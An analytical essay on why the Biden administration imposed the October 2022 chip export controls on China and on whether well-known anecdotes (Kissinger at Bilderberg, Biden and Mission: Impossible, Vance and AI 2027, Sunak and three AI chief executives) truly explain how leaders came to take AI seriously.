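- In August 2022, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan and China responded with large military exercises. Later that month, the administration told the chip company Nvidia privately that it would need a license to sell China its two best AI chips.
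- On September 16, Sullivan said in a speech that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. The Commerce Department announced the full controls on October 7.

ChatGPT can't have prompted the controls, because OpenAI released it on November 30, almost eight weeks after they were announced. Pelosi's visit to Taiwan came too late to explain why officials planned the controls, though it may explain the timing. *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis and Hsia, 2026) quotes one official as saying that China's reaction to the visit "enabled us to pull the trigger".

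### What officials have said about their motives

Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher on technology and geopolitics, spoke to more than ten former officials and experts for a 2025 account in WIRED. Some recalled AGI as an explicit motive. Others said the aim was to deny China specific AI capabilities, and others pointed to weapons work unrelated to AGI. According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, Webster traced the key work to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office.

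The answers Webster collected could all be true. The controls needed support from several agencies, and an official worried about nuclear weapons design could back the same rule as a colleague worried about AGI. Testimony that AGI was a motive is important if it came from the people who designed the controls, but officials who only watched the process from another agency may have been guessing at their colleagues' reasons.

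Chivvis and Hsia's study for the Carnegie Endowment contains the clearest published statement that AGI was a motive for the controls. It draws on interviews with 33 former Biden officials and reports that officials saw restrictions on technology as essential to winning the race to AGI. However, the note on that sentence gives the title of a White House summary of Biden's meeting with Xi Jinping in Bali and the web address of a McKinsey page explaining what AGI is, rather than citing an interview. This mismatch is probably an editing mistake, and an interviewee may well have made the claim, but readers can't tell who made it or whether that person was describing what they thought in 2022 or in 2025.

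Former White House officials said they had expected AI, quantum computing and biotechnology to bring disproportionate gains to whichever country mastered them first. One said the team assumed AI would improve exponentially with computing power, so small early restrictions would have large effects later. These beliefs are close to the strategic view of AGI, but someone could hold them without expecting a machine that matches people at nearly all intellectual work.

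*Walling Off China* never mentions AGI. The officials who spoke to The Wire China said they wanted to protect America's lead in AI because they thought it critical for national security. McGuire explained that "we realized we had a chokepoint" in the supply of chips, and that the Trump administration had shown the government had the legal tools to use it. That explains why the controls seemed feasible, but not what McGuire feared would happen without them.

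Alan Estevez, who ran the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, gave a purely military reason for it in a 2026 interview with The Wire China, *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*. He expected AI to drive future military operations and wanted American forces to have better AI than their opponents, just as they would want better radar. This view fits his career in defense procurement. He took the job in spring 2022, after Biden had approved the plan, so his account is good evidence of why the Commerce Department carried out the policy, but not of what White House staff were thinking in 2021.

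Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told The Wire China that the military explanation was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves", and that the real purpose was economic competition. Ball joined the White House only in 2025, so this is an outsider's interpretation of the 2022 decision. But he may be right that officials prefer a military reason. American officials have long insisted that export controls are for national security and not for economic advantage, so it would be awkward for them to admit to any other purpose.

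### How many witnesses are there?

Webster, The Wire China and the Carnegie study together cite more than 67 interviews, but far fewer people know how the controls began. In a late 2025 interview with the podcast host Jordan Schneider, Buchanan described a small group who arrived at the White House already convinced that computing power was important. He named Chhabra, McGuire, Khan, Teddy Collins and himself (Schneider, in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*). Several of them have given interviews under their own names, and some may also be among the unnamed sources elsewhere.

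The accounts also draw on one another. Most of the Carnegie study's notes on the origin of the controls cite one or both of two interviews in Washington on September 2 and 3, 2025. For the roles of CSET and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the study also relies on an article The Wire China published that same week. An official told Chivvis and Hsia that China's reaction to Pelosi had "enabled" the controls, and an official told The Wire China in similar words that it had created an "enabling environment".

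The two accounts disagree on at least one point, whether chip equipment makers supported the controls, which suggests that neither simply copied the other. Chivvis and Hsia write that these companies generally supported the restrictions because they sold relatively little to China. The Wire China reports that the three largest American equipment makers hired a well-known lobbyist and sent Congress a large number of letters arguing that the controls stifled their ability to compete. Both could be partly right, since one person familiar with the talks said the companies cooperated just enough to win narrower rules.

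All this testimony also dates from a time when the controls were under threat. Trump's second administration began to loosen them in 2025, and the officials who had built them wanted Republicans in Congress to defend them. These officials therefore had a reason to talk about China's military and to credit Trump's first term. It was a bad time to bring up AGI, because Sriram Krishnan, one of Trump's AI advisers, had called the idea of imminent AGI harmful and "effectively proven wrong". But AI had become so important by then that an official might want to be remembered for having foreseen this.

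### Where AGI appears in the documents

The public documents from before ChatGPT's release can't be affected by hindsight. They give several reasons for restricting chips:

| Document | Main reason for restricting chips | Place of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| CSET papers, 2020 | Advanced AI needs advanced chips, which the United States and its allies control | The argument works without it |
| National Security Commission on AI, final report, March 2021 | To keep China about two generations behind in chipmaking | More general AI is something for the government to monitor |
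| Sullivan's speech, September 2022 | Chips are the foundation of many other technologies | Not mentioned |
| The Commerce Department's rule, October 2022 | Weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses | Not mentioned |

The CSET papers made the most specific case for the controls. In *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, Khan and Alexander Mann explained that training a leading AI system could take a month and cost up to $100 million even on the best chips, so anyone limited to older chips would fall behind. Buchanan argued in another paper that progress in AI depended on data, algorithms and computing power, and that computing power was the easiest of the three for governments to control. Chhabra worked on how the United States and its allies could act together. These papers would be very useful both to someone who believed AGI was near and to someone who only wanted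 to stop China from building better drones.

The commission's recommendations were less drastic than the controls that followed. It wanted the government to restrict chipmaking equipment and stay two generations ahead, whereas Sullivan rejected a lead of "a couple of generations" as too small. The former officials whom Chivvis and Hsia interviewed said the goal changed because China could combine many older chips to match a few new ones. This reasoning makes most sense for someone who expects leadership in AI to depend on very large amounts of computing power. It is evidence that the staff's ideas about AI affected the policy's goal as well as their justification for it.

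The rule doesn't mention AGI, but this is only weak evidence that its designers weren't thinking about it. The Commerce Department would probably have left AGI out even if they had been. It had to defend the rule to companies, allies and possibly judges, and nuclear weapons were a much safer justification than a technology that many experts thought was decades away.

The rule's technical details are more useful, because the staff had to choose limits that would achieve what they wanted. The main limit for chips combined a threshold for how many calculations a chip could do, with credit for the low-precision arithmetic common in AI, and a threshold for how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 fell just above both thresholds. Fast connections are especially important for training large AI models, because thousands of chips have to work together on one model. Nuclear weapons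 simulations usually need high-precision arithmetic, which the rule addressed separately with a limit on supercomputers.

The designers of the controls were clearly worried about large-scale AI as well as traditional weapons work. But they also restricted equipment for making flash memory, which stores data in phones and laptops and isn't a bottleneck for training AI. That restriction fits a broader wish to hold back China's chip industry. None of the limits shows whether the designers expected AGI or only much better military AI, since either would be a reason to keep Nvidia's A100 chip out of China.

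Outsiders at the time also concluded that the controls were about AI. Gregory Allen published CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* four days after the announcement, which shows that officials did not make up the emphasis on AI after ChatGPT became famous.

The internal strategy paper from summer 2021 would be the most informative document, but it will probably stay secret until at least 2030, when Biden's records start to open. If it discusses AGI, that would strongly support the officials who told Webster that AGI was a motive. If it discusses only weapons and surveillance, that would cast doubt on their memories, though staff might have left AGI out to avoid sounding strange to the defense secretary.

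### Ben Buchanan in 2020 and 2025

Buchanan is the best source on how one of the designers formed his views, because he has described the process and also published at the time. He told Schneider that he became interested in AI around 2015, when he was working mainly on cyber operations, and became convinced between 2018 and 2020 that it mattered for international affairs. He gave most credit to a 2020 paper on scaling laws, in which OpenAI researchers showed that language models improve predictably with more computing power, data and size. GPT-3, which OpenAI released that May, was further evidence.

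Buchanan's writing supports the dates. *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, his article in Foreign Affairs in summer 2020, argued that policymakers should worry less about data and more about computing power, so he already held this view at the time. But he also said that he and others had worked out the theory in papers from 2019 and 2020, and OpenAI's scaling paper appeared only in January 2020. The scaling paper must have strengthened an idea already circulating at CSET, and may have received too much credit because it is now famous. Several of the people who wrote it also later founded Anthropic, which Buchanan now advises, as he disclosed in the interview.

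None of this shows what Buchanan thought about AGI in 2020. He discussed AGI at length with the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein in March 2025 (Klein (2025), in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*). In an excerpt from the transcript posted online, Buchanan described the administration's work as "building a foundation for something that was coming" after it left office. That could mean Biden's staff had AGI in mind from the start. But they also wrote an executive order on AI in 2023 and a national security memorandum in 2024, and he didn't say which policies he meant or when he began to see them as preparation for AGI.

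Later that year, Buchanan told Schneider that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". He said the administration had justified them by citing nuclear weapons and code-breaking, and that everything in this justification was true. Buchanan was explaining why someone who doubts AGI should still support the controls. He was not denying that AGI was among his own reasons for supporting them.

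An interviewer could try to separate the two by asking him what he thought, in the summer of 2021, AI would be able to do by 2030. The interviewer could also ask whether he wrote it down anywhere, because an email from that summer would be better evidence than his answer.

### Jake Sullivan's planning exercise

Sullivan is important because he had the authority to turn his staff's ideas into policy. The Verge interviewed him in January 2026 for *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. In the introduction, the journalist Tina Nguyen wrote that Sullivan had organized a planning exercise in 2022 on how an AI arms race with China might develop, with scenarios ranging from trade wars to real wars and "possibly even the arrival of AGI". If this is right, the White House was taking AGI seriously in the year of the controls.

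However, the date and the reference to AGI come from Nguyen. In the published interview, Sullivan doesn't say when the exercise took place or mention AGI. He does say the scenarios assumed the export controls would continue, so the administration must already have decided on them. In that case the exercise can't have inspired the controls, which the staff had planned by late 2021. It could have taken place in late 2022, or the introduction could have the year wrong. Participants could probably say whether ChatGPT was out by then, which would narrow down the date.

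In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan also recalled that even before ChatGPT, "we had conviction that AI was going to transform basically everything". His September 2022 speech supports this only in part. He insisted on a large lead in advanced chips, but he named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as the three groups of technologies that would be especially important over the next decade, and he listed AI within computing, alongside microelectronics and quantum technology. Either Sullivan was less focused on AI in 2022 than he now remembers, or he chose not to emphasize it in public three weeks before announcing the controls. Some of his staff were certainly convinced of AI's importance, and "we" could refer mainly to them.

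That would match Sullivan's description of how the office worked. In late 2025 he said that he had created a directorate for technology and national security, and that he was lucky to have staff who pressed him about long-term projects such as chip controls (Schneider, in *Jake Sullivan*). Buchanan said that Sullivan heard the group out and gave them a lot of freedom when few others cared about AI. So Sullivan probably learned the details from his staff, though he had chosen to hire people with these views and backed them from the start.

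By the end of his time in office, Sullivan was expressing the strategic view clearly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that, with three days left in the job, he warned that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America won the AI arms race. He said this more than two years after the first controls, so it doesn't show that he held the same beliefs in 2022. Those beliefs could help explain later measures, such as the worldwide limits on chip exports that the administration announced in January 2025.

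### Did scholars funded by Open Philanthropy bring the idea in?

Several parts of this explanation are unusually well documented. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Records the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show that Matheny hired Buchanan from CSET under a law that lets agencies borrow experts from universities. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university.

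Matheny had also studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom directed, so he must have known the arguments about AGI long before 2021. Open Philanthropy funded CSET through its program on the risks of advanced AI. CSET recommended controls on chips, and its staff went into government and wrote them.

This is strong evidence that CSET's staff had access to power and used it. The evidence that its donors controlled how they used it is much weaker, and the Washington Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

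The newspaper also stresses that Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Open Philanthropy, was an early investor in Anthropic, which later urged the Trump administration to keep the controls. But Anthropic was founded in 2021, so a wish to help it can't explain papers that CSET published in 2020. The Trump administration rescinded the worldwide rule of January 2025, which the newspaper calls "the rule restricting chip exports", but left the October 2022 controls on China in place.

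The designers' later connections to Anthropic are a reason to be cautious about their memories, though not about their motives in 2020. Chhabra now works at Anthropic and has said that the company emphasizes export controls because it sees hardware as America's advantage for the next several years (Schneider, in *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*). An account that makes the controls look wise helps Chhabra, as one of their designers, and Anthropic, which wants to keep them.

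### Did the industry sell the government a race?

Transformer argues that technology companies promoted the idea of an AI race with China to win contracts and avoid regulation. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 that restrictions would leave American companies behind Chinese competitors. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, chaired the National Security Commission on AI, whose 2021 report called for tighter controls on equipment. In another early example, Sam Altman claimed to intelligence officials in 2017 that China had an AGI project.

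The Carnegie study reports that White House staff drew on informal contacts with the leading AI companies when they assessed the risks. Research by an AI company also strengthened Buchanan's belief in computing power.

The main difficulty is that the companies wanted different things. Nvidia stood to lose sales and fought the controls so hard that one official called its lobbying a "scorched-earth campaign". AI developers had more to gain, since the controls would slow their Chinese rivals. But Transformer's clearest examples of companies or investors asking for chip controls to win a race to AGI are from 2024 or later, when the controls already existed. The article says AGI ideas spread in the administration mainly after ChatGPT's release. It also dates controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, to October 2022, although the government first introduced them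 in January 2025.

The article names Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), CSET and the RAND Corporation among those who seem to have shaped the administration's thinking. It also discloses that Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder and funds the center where the article's author is a resident journalist. The claim is more credible because these ties might have been a reason to blame companies and spare the think tanks.

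The industry explanation is therefore more convincing as an explanation of the general mood in Washington than of the controls. By 2021, years of talk about an AI race had probably made officials more willing to listen to a proposal like CSET's, but that influence is hard to trace to any one company.

### Would older China policy have led to the same controls?

Sullivan and Estevez both said that this policy began under Trump's first administration. Sullivan credited that administration with blocking sales of ASML's most advanced machines, and Estevez described a "continuity of action" between the two presidencies. Both men supported the controls and so had reason to make them look bipartisan, but the earlier restrictions are publicly documented.

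Biden also didn't need a theory of AGI to support the controls. According to the officials interviewed for the Carnegie study, he thought it was common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. Four people told The Wire China that he had told his team to "go for the jugular" on economic and technological competition with China more broadly.

The dispute inside the administration suggests, however, that hostility to China was not enough to produce the controls. Treasury officials also distrusted China, but they expected it to catch up whatever the United States did, and preferred to keep it dependent on American chips. Raimondo later proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip roughly as good as one the administration wanted to ban. The White House staff wanted stricter controls than these officials did, partly because they believed much more strongly in the importance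 of computing power.

Another comparison, with Trump's second term, counts against the idea that any American government worried about China would have arrived at the same policy. His administration still competed with China and described AI as a race, but it relaxed the chip controls. It closed the White House directorate that had designed them, and later allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip that both Sullivan and Estevez said they would have blocked. The comparison isn't perfect, because Trump wanted a trade deal and Nvidia had become far richer and more influential by 2025.

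### What difference did belief in AGI make?

The answer depends on which part of the policy one has in mind:

| Part of the policy | Reasons to think it would have happened anyway | Reasons to think the White House group made a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chipmaking equipment | Trump had already restricted ASML's best machines, and the commission recommended going further | They knew which machines China couldn't replace |
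| A ban on the best AI chips | The Pentagon feared that China's military was catching up | Treasury and Commerce wanted weaker limits, and Trump later relaxed the ban |
| The largest possible lead | Little, since the commission had recommended two generations | The reasoning about computing power matches their papers |

As a rough guess, the United States had an 85 percent chance of restricting more chipmaking equipment by the end of 2022 with this group in office, and perhaps a 65 percent chance without it. The chance of a ban on AI chips might have been 75 percent with the group and 25 percent without it. Other people could reasonably choose different numbers, but the group probably had more influence on the chip ban than on the equipment restrictions, because fewer people outside it were asking for the ban.

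That is the influence of the group, not of the belief in AGI. Buchanan and probably all the other designers had come across the idea of AGI by 2021, given where they worked. The record also shows that they believed strongly in the importance of AI and computing power. It is less certain that they had adopted the strategic view of AGI. Some of the people Webster interviewed recalled AGI as a motive, and more likely than not at least one designer had it in mind. But the term has become much more common since 2021, and an official who was thinking of "very powerful AI" then might easily call it AGI now. No public document from before October 2022 shows a named designer giving AGI as the reason for the controls.

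The rule would probably have looked much the same if its designers had believed what they wrote about computing power but had never heard of AGI. They could still have argued that AI would strengthen China's military, and they would still have restricted the same chips.

Concern about AGI may have had more influence at an earlier stage. Open Philanthropy funded CSET because it worried about advanced AI, at a time when few people in Washington were studying AI chips. Without that worry, CSET might not have existed, and nobody might have had a detailed plan when Biden's team took office. Fear of AGI could have helped produce the controls even if Biden and Sullivan never thought about it in 2022. To test this, researchers would need to ask the people who approved CSET's first grant in 2019 whether Open Philanthropy expected CSET to work on chips.

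## Do stories of a single moment of persuasion hold up?

The chip controls came out of years of papers, appointments and drafts. The best-known stories about how powerful people came to take AI seriously are much shorter, and each has one main scene:

| Person | The story | Who told it first, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Kissinger | He nearly skipped a conference session on AI, and it gripped him | Kissinger, about three years later |
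| Joe Biden | He watched a film about a rogue AI, then signed an executive order on AI | An aide, within about four months |
| JD Vance | He read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon surpasses people | Vance, within seven weeks of its publication |
| Rishi Sunak | Three heads of AI companies visited him, and his government began to talk about existential threats | Downing Street and the newspapers, within a day |

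All four scenes probably took place, but the dated records contain little evidence that any of them changed the person's beliefs, except perhaps in Kissinger's case.

### Henry Kissinger and the conference session

Kissinger, secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford, surprised many people by writing about AI at the age of 95. In his Atlantic essay *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), he recalled a conference on transatlantic issues three years earlier. He was about to skip the session on AI, but the start of the talk, he wrote, "held me in my seat". The speaker described a program that would soon challenge champions at the board game Go.

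The essay doesn't name the conference. The best match is the June 2015 Bilderberg meeting in Austria. Bilderberg is a private annual gathering of politicians, executives and academics from Europe and North America. The published 2015 agenda, which The Washington Times (2015) reproduced, includes artificial intelligence. The guest list in Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Liste der Bilderberg-Teilnehmer veröffentlicht* (2015) includes Kissinger, Google's executive chairman Eric Schmidt and Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind built the Go program AlphaGo.

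Some later accounts put the conference in 2016. The guest lists can't settle the year, because City A.M.'s *Bilderberg meets today* shows that all three men were also expected at the 2016 meeting. The agendas help more, since Bilderberg Meetings (2016) lists "technological innovation" as a topic but not AI. AlphaGo had also beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by then, so a speaker in June 2016 is unlikely to have described it as a program that would soon challenge champions.

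The match with the 2015 meeting is an inference. TIME's *Henry Kissinger’s Last Crusade*, a 2021 interview with Kissinger and Schmidt, mentions Bilderberg only in the journalist's introduction, which gives the year as 2016. Bilderberg takes no minutes and forbids participants to reveal who spoke. The Guardian guessed beforehand that Google's people would lead the session, according to Truthdig's *What We Know (and Don’t Know) About This Year’s Bilderberg Meeting*. A researcher could ask the historian Niall Ferguson and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, who both appear on the 2015 list and later worked with Kissinger.

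Kissinger's story changed as he retold it. Schmidt doesn't appear in the 2018 essay, but in February 2019 Kissinger told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that Schmidt had encouraged him to attend the session, according to *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration* (2019), a report in the student newspaper The Tech. By late 2021 the two men were promoting a book on AI that they had written with the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, and Kissinger told Newsweek that Schmidt had stopped him from skipping the session. In the December 2021 transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology*, Schmidt "stood in the door of the room" and urged Kissinger to go back in, whereas the 2018 essay had Kissinger in his seat.

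Journalists changed the story further. Fortune (2023), citing the TIME interview, reported that Schmidt had invited Kissinger to the conference itself, although Kissinger had been going to Bilderberg meetings for decades. Reports of Kissinger's MIT talk also disagree about when he said the conference took place. The Tech gives 2016, while Wladawsky-Berger (2019), who attended the talk, gives 2015. This can be checked against a video of the talk. The later date may come from confusion with AlphaGo's famous match in 2016, and ChatGPT's release could similarly distort other people's dates.

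Kissinger may have left Schmidt out of the 2018 essay because Bilderberg's rules forbid naming other participants, so the omission doesn't show that he invented Schmidt's role. The description of the Go program is a clearer sign of faulty memory. In the essay, the speaker describes a machine that knew only the basic rules and learned by playing against itself, but the AlphaGo of 2015 learned first from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero, which started from the rules alone, appeared in October 2017, about seven months before the essay. Kissinger probably mixed the talk with something he learned later.

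Schmidt begins the story elsewhere, with a meeting at Bilderberg. In 2021 he told the podcast host Tim Ferriss that he had met Kissinger there about 12 years earlier, and that Kissinger had said Google was going to destroy the world, so Schmidt invited him to speak at the company (Ferriss, in *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*). In the TIME interview, Schmidt said that this visit "got him thinking", and Kissinger agreed that it was how he got into the subject. But Kissinger also said that his worry at the time was a single company's power over the information people see.

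Both versions could be true if the visit made Kissinger worry about Google and the conference made him worry about AI. It is harder to reconcile their accounts of when they became friends. Kissinger told the Council on Foreign Relations that he didn't know Schmidt very well when Schmidt urged him back into the room at the 2015 conference. Schmidt says they had become friends after the speech at Google, which seems to have taken place years earlier.

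The Nation's *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* asked whether the Go talk was really the first Kissinger had heard of such things. He had thought about computers before. In the foreword to *Genesis* (Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt, 2024), Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, describes a January 1968 paper in which Kissinger proposed using computers to help officials cope with too much information. After a year in the White House, Kissinger tried to get a computer of his own, but the CIA turned him down. Ferguson thinks Kissinger was bound to take an interest in AI because he had made his name writing about nuclear weapons.

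In a chapter of *World Order* (2014) on technology and human consciousness, Kissinger worried that easy access to information would weaken knowledge and wisdom. He made much the same complaint about the internet in the 2018 essay. The session can't have been the source of that worry, although it may well have introduced him to machines that learn.

The session probably didn't give Kissinger the strategic view of AGI either. He devoted most of the 2018 essay to whether people would still understand a world run by machines whose reasoning they couldn't follow. He did note that other countries had made AI a national project, and wanted the United States to give it high priority. But in December 2021, when Schmidt told the Council on Foreign Relations that "we're really in a race to build general intelligence", Kissinger replied that a technological edge is not decisive in itself if a country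 can't explain what the edge is for.

By then Kissinger had been discussing AI with Schmidt for years. The essay reports that informal discussions after the conference increased his concerns. Kissinger told TIME that Schmidt had organized small seminars every three or four weeks, and that the three authors then met every Sunday afternoon for a year. Schmidt also introduced him to Hassabis and to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to EDRM's *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book* (2025). If anything brought Kissinger closer to the strategic view, it was more likely these conversations than one talk about Go.

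Schmidt credits Kissinger. At the Nixon Library in March 2025, he said that before Kissinger took up the subject, "none of us were talking about" what AI would do to governance and society (Nixon Foundation). That may be true of Schmidt's own circle, but Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014. Each co-author has publicly described the other's role in flattering terms, which makes it hard to tell who persuaded whom.

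The 2015 meeting in Austria had about 140 participants, according to DW's *Ripe for conspiracy theorists?* (2015). One of them was Ursula von der Leyen, then Germany's defense minister. She had the same opportunity as Kissinger to hear the talk, but nobody cites the meeting as the source of her forecast ten years later that AI would soon approach human reasoning.

### Joe Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

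On October 30, 2023, the day Biden signed his executive order on AI, the Associated Press published an account of how he had become interested in the subject, *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023). It reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David. The film's villain is an AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes.

Their source was Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who watched the film with the president. Reed said that "if he hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI" before the film, Biden "saw plenty more to worry about". Reed allows there that Biden may already have been worried, and he doesn't mention the order.

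The dates show that Biden was already considering the dangers of AI before he saw the film. It opened in American cinemas on July 12, 2023. He had discussed those dangers with his science advisers on April 4 and dropped in on a White House meeting with the heads of leading AI companies on May 4. In June he met researchers and advocates in San Francisco and, according to Boak and O'Brien, told them to take as long as they needed. Boak and O'Brien don't say which weekend he watched the film, but even an advance copy is unlikely to have reached him before April.

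The political scientist Daniel Drezner followed what happened to Reed's remark. In Drezner, in *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, he lists headlines from outlets that repackaged the anecdote, including these:

- **Deadline:** Biden's concern about AI "grew" after he watched the film.
- **Entertainment Weekly:** Biden signed the order "after watching" the film.
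- **People:** Biden "felt more pressure" to create safeguards.
- **The AV Club:** Biden "apparently started taking AI seriously" after watching it.

Drezner found that none of these stories added any information about the order to the Associated Press's reporting. He argues that the headlines imply the film inspired the order. That is a little unfair to Deadline, whose headline is close to what Reed said. Entertainment Weekly put two real events in order and left readers to infer that the first caused the second. Only the AV Club's headline contradicts the record outright, since Biden had been holding meetings about AI for months.

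Drezner guesses that fake images and voices affected Biden more than the film did, and that the film affected Reed more than Biden, though he admits this is speculation. The first guess has some support, because Boak and O'Brien report that the possibility of false images and sounds led Biden to prioritize labels and watermarks for AI-generated material. Reed told them that Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software clone a voice from three seconds of speech.

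The contents of the order don't entirely rule out the film's influence, however. The film's AI also imitates a character's voice to deceive the hero, so a president worried about voice cloning after watching it would have wanted the same labels. The order's requirement that developers share safety tests seems closer to the film's main plot, but Politico reported that RAND had helped draft that part.

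Reed was well placed to report which film was shown at Camp David, but less well placed to report what Biden thought of it. He was also promoting the order that day, and describing a president who worried about AI on his weekends made it sound urgent. Still, his claim was modest, and Biden probably did find the film unsettling. There is no sign that the order would have been different if he hadn't seen it.

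### JD Vance and *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published on April 3, 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research and quickly become far more capable than people, while the United States and China race each other. In one of its two endings, humans go extinct. Many people in AI policy were therefore excited to hear in May that the vice president had read it.

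The source is an interview Vance gave in Rome to the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, who had interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast the week before. In the transcript, which the newspaper published on May 21, Vance lists several worries about AI, such as a world with no cybersecurity. He then says, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," and adds that he didn't listen to the podcast. Vance doesn't name the paper, but he almost certainly meant "AI 2027".

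Vance brought up the paper himself, on the record, less than seven weeks after it came out. That makes his remark unusually good evidence that he had come across it, though he could have read a summary or only part of it.

Vance's mention of the paper isn't evidence that it persuaded him. He said he was worried "about this stuff" just before he mentioned it, but he didn't say the paper was the reason. Douthat asked his next question before Vance could say what he thought of it. The dangers Vance had listed are more ordinary than the paper's central prediction, that automated AI research will soon produce superintelligence. He also expected AI to make most workers more productive instead of replacing them.

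Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. This fits one half of *AI 2027*, in which each country is afraid to slow down, but Vance didn't need the paper to think of it. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, two months before the paper appeared, he had said that the United States led the world in AI and intended to stay ahead, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI.

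There are hints that Vance had become somewhat more worried. At a Senate hearing in July 2024, he suspected large technology companies of talking about danger to get regulations that suited them. In Rome he took at least some of the dangers seriously, and said that the Catholic Church was better equipped than the American government to provide moral leadership on AI. That last idea is very unlikely to have come from *AI 2027*. The change in tone could also reflect the audience, since he was talking at length to a fellow Catholic rather than addressing a summit or a Senate committee.

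An interviewer could ask Vance who gave him the paper and which part he found least convincing. His staff might have an email that shows when he received it.

### Rishi Sunak and the three chief executives

On May 24, 2023, Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street. In a joint statement, they said they had discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". The Guardian reported the next day that Downing Street had acknowledged an existential risk from AI for the first time. Two weeks later, Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. The timing suggests that the three executives may have converted him, but does not prove it.

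But earlier documents show that at least a few officials knew of the argument well before the executives arrived. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, Boris Johnson's government promised to take seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI that doesn't do what people want. A March 2023 white paper on AI regulation was mostly about encouraging innovation, but also mentioned existential risk from AGI as an unlikely danger that the government should monitor.

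In April the government had also announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large systems behind products like ChatGPT. The week before the meeting, on his way to a summit in Japan, Sunak told reporters that AI would need guardrails. The executives may have made him more worried, but he probably agreed to see all three of them partly because he was already worried.

A later account supports this. In January 2025 the journalist Billy Perrigo, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, wrote in TIME magazine that Sunak surprised his visitors by turning the conversation from economic opportunities to risks. According to the article, he wanted to know why they had signed a declaration that compared the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. This account has its own problem, because the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published that declaration on May 30, six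 days after the meeting.

Sunak might have seen an advance copy, since the organizers were collecting signatures before then. Or the two sources might have mixed up the meeting with the following week, when he told reporters that the government was looking at the declaration very carefully. A diary or briefing note from May 24 could show which happened. The sources are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether they worked for Sunak or for the companies. An adviser to Sunak would have more reason than an executive's assistant to remember that the prime minister raised the subject himself.

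Reporting from the time offers other explanations. In September 2023 Politico traced the government's new concern to people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has funded much of the work on extreme AI risk. Boak and O'Brien mention that Sunak hoped to make Britain a hub for AI safety, which would have appealed to a prime minister looking for an international role after Brexit. The release of GPT-4 in March and a widely publicized open letter calling for a pause could have influenced Sunak, his advisers and the newspapers at the same time.

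The record shows a real change between March, when the white paper treated extreme risks almost as an afterthought, and June, by which time they were the subject of a summit. The meeting was part of that change, and it was when many people first noticed it. To find out what caused the change, researchers would need drafts of the joint statement and the advice Sunak received in April, when his officials were setting up the taskforce.

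### Why true stories can be wrong about causes

These stories spread partly because they are easy to repeat. Several outlets based articles on Reed's single interview without calling anyone. A story about a Tom Cruise film would also appeal more to editors than one about two meetings of the president's science advisers.

These stories also suit people on opposing sides. Supporters of Biden's order could use the film story to show that he was curious about the technology, and opponents could use it to show that he got his policy from Hollywood. People who fear AGI were glad to hear that Vance had read *AI 2027*, while their critics could cite his remark as proof that alarmists had reached the White House. Neither side had much reason to ask whether the paper influenced him.

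It is also easier to verify that these scenes happened than to verify their effects. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read a long scenario about it or to invite the heads of AI companies to a meeting, so the interest often comes before the event. Readers tend to assume that whatever followed the event was a result of it, and they can mistake the event for the source of a belief that helped to bring it about.

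Tens of millions of people saw the *Mission: Impossible* film, and most of them presumably formed no new views on AI policy. If Biden was receptive, something other than the film must have made him so, such as his briefings or the aides who were already drafting the order.

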